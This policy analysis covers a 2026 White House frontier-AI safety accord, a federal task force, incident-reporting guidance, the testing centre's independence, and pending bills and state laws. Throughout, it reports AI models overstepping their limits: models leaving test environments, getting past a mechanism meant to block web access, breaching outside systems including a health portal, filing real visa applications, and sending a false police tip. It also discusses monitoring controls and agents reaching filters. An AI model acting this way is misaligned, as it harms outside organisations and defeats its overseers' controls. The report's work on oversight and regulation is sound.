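*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic had made their first disclosures by the start of August. Meta followed within days, and Anthropic revealed a further case in September. *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (New Vision, 2026), a report from the news agency AFP, adds Google to these companies and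 lists government agencies among the targets.

One target was Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. In August, OpenAI disclosed that the model responsible had got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the web (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

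By then, pressure for rules was growing. On 21 September, more than 20 governments, including Germany and Canada, signed a declaration demanding mandatory testing and outside review of the most capable models, according to New Vision. The United States did not sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for slower AI development, and on 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

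The next day, Trump hosted more than 30 guests, most of them technology executives, for lunch at the White House. The accord they discussed had started with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. He sat next to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, at the dinner, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before the lunch. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials had helped shape it.

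The Biden administration had negotiated the 2023 commitments with developers, as The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* describes. In 2026, one of the companies making the commitments wrote the first draft of the accord. This may help explain why the accord covers companies' internal arrangements in much more detail than their obligations to anyone outside.

### What the companies promised

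The accord has under 400 words of text and a page of signatures. It is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", the name used in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord is meant for companies that train and deploy frontier models, but it sets no threshold for which models count as frontier. The details below come mainly from webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report that follows the text closely.

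First, each company should have "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls should cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". Limiting this to unintended access is sensible, since Northfield may want a model to attack a practice network. Monitoring models during training is better than just promising to test them before release, because the summer's break-ins happened during the developers' own testing.

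Second, the company should empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The accord does not specify what powers the team should have. On the day of the lunch, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A team that could only send more warnings might have made no difference, but one that could stop a test might have prevented a break-in.

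Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so an auditor could truthfully approve a weak control. Suppose Northfield's monitoring software is meant to catch 90% of attempts by a model to leave its test environment. The auditor stages 200 attempts and the software catches 184, or 92%, so the control is operating as intended even though it missed 16 attempts. If Northfield had aimed for 99%, the same software would have failed the audit.

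The company also appears free to choose its own evaluator and keep the findings private, as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) noted. The accord does not set out any qualifications for evaluators. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) appears under the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. At least one set of criteria was available, a framework for AI safety audits that the start-up AIUC had released the year before with input from several AI companies. The signatories did not commit to that framework or any other.

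Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and should make sure that problems are fixed. This could matter most, because it gives the internal team a way around executives who ignore it. Public companies in the United States have a similar arrangement for their accounts, in which a committee of independent directors hires and oversees the outside auditor. The accord does not give its committee the power to hire or dismiss the safety auditor, so executives could choose who examines their own controls. Directors may also be less independent at some companies than at others. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace directors who displease him.

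Beyond the four layers, the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices as models improve. They can do this much faster than a standards body. But private meetings of six companies would not satisfy the federal requirements for a voluntary consensus standard. An electricity company such as Lakeside would have no say, though it might have to accept the result.

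The closing paragraph raises the possibility of legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The companies commit themselves to the steps whether or not anyone requires them. This is a weaker reference to law than in 2023, when the White House called that year's commitments a first step towards binding obligations. The 2026 commitments have no end date, however, whereas those of 2023 were to last until regulation replaced them.

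### Who signed and who did not

Six people signed alongside Trump: Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is part of his company SpaceX.

Microsoft and Amazon were the most important companies that did not sign. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, were both at the lunch, so their companies had the chance to sign. New Vision pointed out that Microsoft develops its own models and holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft had also agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, so not signing is poor evidence that it opposes all scrutiny.

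Only five of the sixteen companies that made the 2023 commitments signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The sixth signatory, xAI, had not joined the 2023 commitments. Several of the other eleven, such as Adobe and Salesforce, mainly build products for businesses and never developed frontier models, so the signatories of the accord more closely match the companies whose models cause the most concern. The accord still does not cover other American developers of frontier models, and it has no procedure for joining later.

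### Comparison with the 2023 commitments

The accord did not cancel the earlier promises, so the five companies on both lists have now made both sets.

| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Test models with staff and independent experts | Monitor models during training and deployment |
| Outside audit of the company's controls | No | Yes |
| Board oversight | No | Yes, by an independent committee |
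| Public reports on major new models | Yes | No |
| Sharing information on risks with governments | Yes | No |
| Security of model weights | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Bias, privacy and AI-generated media | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Deadlines in the text | None | None |
| Penalties | None | None |
| A named body to verify compliance | None | None |

The new parts address a weakness in the 2023 text, which set out what companies should do but not who inside a company should make sure it happened. A developer could promise to test for hacking ability and leave that to the managers who were trying to meet a launch date. Under the accord, an internal team, an outside auditor and some of the company's directors should check on those managers.

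The accord does not require companies to inform outsiders, even the owner of a system that a company's model has entered. According to the text, the four layers are meant to give customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended, but every report goes to the board. If another agent broke into an Australian government portal, its developer could comply with all four layers and still wait three months before telling the Australian government.

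Scoring the accord as Wang and colleagues scored the 2023 commitments would be even harder. An outsider could learn whether a company has an auditor and a board committee if the company announces them, but not what the auditor found or whether the committee acted on it.

### How people read it

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he said the executives "understand that they have to self-police". He preferred self-policing to regulation because of competition with China, which he expected one side to win and the other to lose. He promised the same day never to "stifle" the technology. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also praised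 working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. He also called the meeting "the Bretton Woods of Super Intelligence", after the 1944 conference on the post-war economy. The comparison overstates what the meeting produced. At Bretton Woods, 44 countries agreed to set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which had their own staff, money and rules. The six companies at the White House jointly arranged only future meetings.

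Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start". He told reporters that the technology "has very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". He was more upbeat about working with the president, saying "we can win safely", according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Zuckerberg also called the accord "a start", but for a different reason: he wanted something the whole industry could agree to, which would explain why the text is short and general. Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". That describes six rivals writing standards together reasonably well, but it fits the audits less well because outsiders are supposed to carry them out.

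Outside critics focused on enforcement. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked who would punish a company that broke the principles. He considered the audit the most powerful tool in the document but did not expect it to stop incidents. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to rely so heavily on companies to police themselves, because the consequences of break-ins will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation, arguing that competition drives developers to make unsafe decisions and the public bears the consequences.

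Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan viewed the accord more favourably. He thought it balanced regulation against the freedom to innovate, and noted that innovation also produces better safety methods.

Pascal's argument is stronger, because the accord does nothing about the competition he describes. A company that delays a model to fix its controls still loses customers to one that does not, and no rule makes the second company wait. The record on the first layer also supports the critics. Leading developers already had internal controls of the kind the accord recommends, as Deutscher observed, and these had not kept the models contained, so promising to have them changes little. The accord could improve matters through its second, third and fourth layers, if companies use them to find out why the controls failed.

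The FTC's power to pursue deceptive claims partly answers Barbry's question about punishment. The accord suits such a case better than much of the 2023 text does, because whether a company has hired an auditor is a matter of fact. The signatories also said the four layers were meant to give their customers confidence, which would help the FTC argue that the promise mattered to those customers. Such a case would still be untested, and the agency would have to be willing to bring it against companies the president had just praised. Barbry thought that voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside" when demands for regulation are growing.

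### What the signatories have done since

The accord had no timetable for two months. On 3 December the six companies met members of the administration's AI task force, which Trump had set up after the lunch, and agreed on some dates. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House's statement about the dates.

| Date | What each company should have done |
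|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced how and when it will put its technical controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance (an aim only) |

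The dates are voluntary, and none of them sets a deadline for an auditor to finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Their order is also a little odd, because if Northfield had signed, it would hire its auditor a month before it had to have any standards for the auditor to check. The auditor could spend January learning how the company's systems work, but a first board meeting at the end of that month might have very little to review.

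The statement refers to minimum "internal" standards, which could mean one set that all six companies share or six different sets. If each company writes its own, customers will not be able to compare the audit results. A company with demanding standards could look worse than one with lax standards, as in the example of the monitoring software.

Still, the dates improve on the original text. Anyone can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. The companies must also announce their plans for technical controls, which is the accord's first public disclosure requirement. The White House has set no minimum content for the announcement, so it could be a detailed schedule or a general statement of intent.

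As of early December 2026, none of the six companies is known to have announced that it has appointed an auditor or formed a board committee under the accord, and no safety standard is known to have come from the meetings they promised to hold. Some may have acted without announcing it, and several already had safety teams and outside testers before they signed. But the deadline for hiring auditors suggests that not all of them had already done so.

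## The Super Intelligence Force and the testing centre's independence

The accord named no official to follow up on the companies' promises. On 4 October 2026, five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force of senior officials called the Super Intelligence Force. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, the task force coordinates federal AI policy and the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

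### The task force and its powers

Four officials lead the task force alongside their existing jobs:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who is a vice chair
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC
- Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency

The four report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of them comes from the Commerce Department, whose testing centre has the agreements with developers, or from DHS, which works with infrastructure operators.

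Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority and no budget. It cannot fine developers, demand their documents or stop a release. Its leaders have some power over developers through their own agencies. For example, the FTC can demand documents in an investigation, and the Pentagon can decide whose models to buy. As long as all the task force's members are federal officials, FACA does not apply to it, so it can meet without public notice or minutes.

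The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Counting from the meeting, the period ends on 12 February 2027. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord, and Michael is building a system for developers to report incidents. The president's science council is supposed to write the report on AI risk. According to a White House account that Bloomberg obtained, the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

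By 6 December, 52 of the 120 days had passed. The task force's most definite result was the set of dates it had agreed with the accord's six signatories on 3 December, including the end-of-year deadline for hiring auditors.

Trump had also mentioned a ten-person committee on AI safety. Reports of the October announcement list the four leaders but don't mention the committee, so it is unclear whether the task force replaced it or Trump still plans to appoint it.

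### The demand for incident reports

The task force took its first action before it had a charter, after an incident involving visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) gives the State Department's account. On 8 October Anthropic told the department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic had set the model to work on a practice copy of the form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and used it. The department processed none of the applications and said that its systems were never compromised.

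The next day, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported that the task force was demanding that developers immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but did not specify penalties or a means of enforcement. Its leaders also warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

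The task force has no basis in statute, so the duty is not law, even though it is called mandatory. A developer that ignored the demand would still be taking a risk, especially if it wanted Pentagon contracts.

On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance on incidents with AI agents, which defines some of what a developer might report. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator set up. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. In a cybersecurity incident, by contrast, the target is a computer system or its information. A "near-miss" is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

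The table applies these definitions to four invented events. In each, Northfield is testing an agent, and the electricity company Lakeside is the outsider at risk.

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent should practise on a copy of Lakeside's public form for reporting power cuts, but files false reports on the real one | Yes | Probably not, since it did not break into anything |
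| The agent leaves a practice network and breaks into Lakeside's server | Yes | Yes |
| A criminal hides instructions on a web page, and the agent follows them into Lakeside's server | No, because the criminal is the primary cause | Yes |
| The agent tries to leave the practice network, but a filter stops it | No, but probably a near-miss | No |

The last event harms nobody, but it may be the most useful one to report. If five developers report that an agent reached the same kind of filter, a sixth can strengthen its own before an agent gets through. The guidance covers near-misses for this reason. It also asks companies to keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, find the root cause and improve their controls before restarting the system.

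Deciding how fast a report should arrive is harder. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A rule requiring companies to report within three days of discovery would have shortened only the delay between detection and notification, and the tip would still have been in police files for about two months. A stricter rule could require developers to review their agents' logs every week, but Northfield cannot tell from the word "immediately" whether it has to do that.

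Companies also have reasons to keep reports short and vague. Hoefer notes that a candid report sets out what failed, when engineers knew about it and which safeguards fell short, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. This risk is greater because Ferguson helps lead the task force. Stan reported that Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the research nonprofit METR over agents that escaped from test environments. A developer that follows the task force's instructions could therefore be supplying Ferguson with evidence.

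American aviation deals with the same problem by giving the two jobs to different agencies. Pilots send confidential reports of unsafe events to NASA, which removes identifying details, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally agrees not to use the reports to punish them. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. An equivalent for AI would need someone other than the FTC's chairman to receive reports, and a promise about their use that also binds the FTC. The promise would need exceptions like those in aviation, or a reckless company could escape punishment just by reporting first.

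### A self-regulatory organisation

*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may allow leading companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. In American finance, a self-regulatory organisation is a private body that regulates its members under a statute and a federal agency's supervision. The best-known example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Clayton chaired from 2017 to 2020, supervises FINRA.

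Suppose a broker keeps trading shares with a retired customer's savings to earn commissions. FINRA's rules, which the SEC approved, forbid this. FINRA's staff can demand the firm's records, and a hearing panel can fine the broker or bar him from the industry. He can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. His firm cannot leave FINRA and keep trading securities for the public, because federal law requires nearly every firm that does so to belong.

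AI has few of these parts:

| Part | Stockbrokers | Frontier AI developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms serving the public | Six companies signed the accord, while Microsoft and Amazon did not |
| Rules | FINRA writes them, and the SEC approves most of them | The six promised to meet and agree on standards |
| Inspections | FINRA examiners can demand records | Each company hires its own auditor |
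| Punishment | Fines, suspension or expulsion | None under the accord |
| Supervisor | The SEC can change FINRA's rules and overturn its penalties | A task force without statutory power |

Northfield and its rivals could create some of the missing parts by contract if they set up a body, gave it the right to inspect their test environments and agreed to pay fines. But a company facing a large fine could leave when the contract allowed it, and one that never joined would owe nothing, so compulsory membership needs a statute.

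The proposal still has advantages. FINRA's members fund it through fees, so it does not compete for federal money, and it can hire people who know the industry. The government's own AI testing centre gets $10 million a year. A body funded by fees from companies as rich as Google and Meta could afford far more testers, and it could rewrite a rule as soon as a new kind of agent made it obsolete.

An AI body would also depend on the companies it was supposed to discipline. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, for failing to police Nasdaq dealers, some of whom had coordinated their price quotes at investors' expense. The association had rules, inspectors and the power to fine, but it changed only when the SEC forced it to, and an AI body would start with no equivalent agency overseeing it.

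### When competitors agree on limits

The Nasdaq dealers also faced an antitrust case from the Justice Department, and AI developers could face one for different reasons. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A shared method of testing models would probably survive a challenge, especially if outsiders could help write it and each company decided for itself what to do with the results. An agreement to hold back better products is much riskier.

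Suppose Northfield and two competitors agree not to sell any model that scores above 80 on a hacking test until they have better safeguards. Customers who want a stronger model to defend their networks cannot buy it, and none of the three companies has to worry that another will release one first. The agreement might prevent a disaster, but it would also look to a customer's lawyer like three companies agreeing to limit the quality of what they sell.

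An AI agreement may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public. Ferguson could promise that the FTC would not challenge an AI agreement, but that would not bind state attorneys general or private customers, who can sue for three times their losses.

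The problem became more pressing on 30 November, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower score.

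On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. His objection matters for antitrust as well as safety, because a limit that companies can easily evade would have little public benefit to weigh against any harm to competition.

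Companies have safer ways to reach the same result. Antitrust law generally lets them lobby Congress together for a law that limits them all. Each company can also adopt a limit alone, but it would risk losing customers. A third option is section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the law Biden used for his reporting rule. It gives companies a defence against antitrust suits over voluntary agreements made for national defence, if they follow its procedures. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used section 708 during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

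In finance, government supervision can also protect companies from antitrust suits. In 2007 the Supreme Court held in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* that securities law barred an antitrust suit against investment banks, partly because the SEC was actively supervising their conduct. If Congress put an AI body under active government supervision, members would find the body's rules harder to ignore and might also face less antitrust risk in agreeing on them.

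### The new name

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs the executive branch to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" as far as the law permits. For now, the new term keeps the statutory definition of the old one in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. In federal usage, the new term therefore includes systems such as a hospital program that predicts missed appointments.

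Developers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The two meanings are now easy to confuse. If Altman and Brockman propose limits on superintelligence, for example, they mean the hypothetical intellect, not the hospital program. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to send Congress an updated legal definition.

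Agencies have applied the order unevenly. The State Department told staff to use the new term in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to change legal language or historical records, according to *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). Some agencies were still using "AI" in early December, although Trump had called people who avoid his term "the enemy". On 4 December he conceded that the technology "might be too super" at times.

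CAISI, whose name contained the old term, had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by 12 October. Turnover in its leadership was probably a bigger problem than the new name. Chris Fall, who became director after the White House dropped Collin Burns, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026), a Chinese-language report based on Reuters. The head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director since then.

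### Who the testers report to

CAISSI's staff formally answer to Lutnick through the head of NIST, but the White House has been involved since about April, when Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre with him. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information in which a White House official described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI.

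On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, in a story carried by ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the conversations and spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions.

The claim that the White House wants more direct control of the centre is fairly well supported. The official who spoke to The Information had already described something similar, and the White House did not deny the claim. Its statement covered the task force, the risk report and American leadership in AI, but did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. It is not known how often staff report, which office receives the reports or whether that office sees test results before Lutnick does.

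The centre was never independent in the way a court is, although the Associated Press calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. Lutnick could already set its priorities, and Biden's 2024 memorandum had required annual reports to the president. But the memorandum was a written instruction with a schedule and a stated subject, while an informal request leaves no public record of what officials asked for or what they did with the answer.

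Political pressure could distort a test report without anyone changing a number. Suppose Northfield's model writes a working attack on power-station software in 12 of 40 attempts, while its leading competitor's model succeeds in 16. A report could accurately state that Northfield's model succeeded nearly a third of the time, or that it was less dangerous than the competitor's. Officials would prefer the first statement if they were in a dispute with Northfield, and the second if they had just praised the company at the White House.

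Officials could also influence which models the centre tests, which tasks it chooses and whether anyone outside sees the results. CAISI guarded against this with DeepSeek V4 Pro by choosing its benchmarks in advance, but the precaution works only if staff can refuse a request from someone senior to add a test afterwards. Refusing would be difficult for an acting director who could lose the job at any time.

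Developers may share less with the centre if they suspect that what they tell it reaches officials who are negotiating with them over contracts or export controls.

Still, there is a good case for bringing the work together, because the NSA, the Commerce Department, the Treasury and CISA each handle part of it. If an agent from Northfield got into Lakeside's control room at night, someone would have to decide quickly which agency calls whom. A White House office can settle an argument between two departments, which a small centre inside NIST cannot do. Supporters of the closer relationship also told the Associated Press that it could bring more attention and perhaps more money to the centre, whose budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

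Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists took the opposing view that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should handle technology this powerful on the public's behalf. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the AI industry. No altered result is known, but CAISSI publishes so little that outsiders would struggle to find one. In August members of Congress asked why the centre had stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Its November draft on measuring uplift draws no conclusions about any model.

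Car safety shows that a tester can be useful inside the executive branch. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration belongs to the Transportation Department, and a political appointee runs it. It publishes its crash-test results, so a manufacturer or a rival can challenge them. The White House could likewise coordinate the agencies' work on AI while CAISSI published its methods and scores for every model on sale, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

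Fixed publication dates would help as well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics announces the dates of its monthly jobs reports long in advance, and the president's economic advisers normally see the figures only the day before. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the bureau's head hours after a weak report. The schedule did not protect her job, but the figures were already public.

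## Bills in Congress and state laws that make duties binding

Congress has never passed a law establishing the testing centre, which is why Lutnick could rename it and change its priorities with a press statement. Two bills in 2024 would have written the centre, then called AISI, into law. Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young led the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have authorised its voluntary testing and its work on standards. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, led a bill to set up a similar centre at NIST under another name. Committees approved the bills in July and September. In October more than 60 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to act before the end of the year.

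Neither bill got a floor vote, and both expired when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Without a vote, it is hard to say who would have opposed them. The election probably did more to stop the bills than any argument about testing. In November 2024 Republicans won the White House and both chambers on a platform that promised to repeal Biden's AI order, so they had little reason to spend the last weeks of the session making permanent something the order had created.

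The Senate text later reappeared in a much larger draft. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would have established the centre in law under a director appointed by the commerce secretary. That would have made the centre harder to abolish, but no more independent of the secretary.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released that draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the draft would give the centre $100 million a year, ten times its current budget. Seven weeks later the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which does not mention the centre and gives the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security.

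The July bill applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one before:

- **Every frontier developer** publishes a report on each new model and tells the under secretary about critical safety incidents.
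- **Large developers**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, also publish a safety framework, comply with it and undergo an independent audit every year.
- **Very large developers**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending, also hire a government-licensed verifier, which can see unredacted records at any time.

The verifier judges whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree. Under the White House accord, by contrast, an auditor checks only whether controls work as the company intends.

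A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. An order based on a preliminary finding expires after 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

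These rules would also constrain the government. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe only through an emergency order. An administration that cited such a threat to repeat the government's suspension of Anthropic would have to put its reasons in writing and defend them before a judge.

Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it lets states go further than the federal rules and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

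### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require companies to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. The June 2026 executive order states in section 3 that it does not authorise this kind of licensing.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, proposed the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals because government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies' own staff used them. The testing centre could also limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require meaningful human oversight of the work. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders, such as breaking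 into Lakeside's server.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government staff inside companies |
| Approval needed for every release | No | Yes | No, but models must meet federal standards |
| Can the government block a dangerous model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
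| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Revised text; July version in committee | Introduced | Discussion draft |

All three would end companies' current freedom to decline a test, but they would take time to work. The SAFE AI Act would give the secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. If that happened in March 2027, Northfield could release several models before an evaluator arrived in September 2028.

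The regulator would also need staff. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, warned that a compulsory check in an earlier proposal "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If an evaluator costs $250,000 a year, CAISI's $10 million pays for 40 people, or eight for each of the five developers with testing agreements, with nobody left to test Chinese models. The institute also observed that because there are only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors from nothing. This supports the SAFE AI Act's design, provided Congress funds it.

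None of the three bills is close to passing. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unpassed bills expire, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump has opposed regulation, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have discussed another bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a plan that would let the government stop releases but would override state AI laws. By October the two senators still appeared far from a deal, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

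### What the states require

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's broad AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability, and three such bills have become law.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law does not require an outside audit.

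New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same revenue threshold but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

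The revenue threshold can miss a young company that builds a dangerous model before it has many customers. If Northfield had sales of $200 million and had spent $3 billion on AI in three years, it would avoid the main duties in California and New York but count as a large developer under the July FRONTIER Act.

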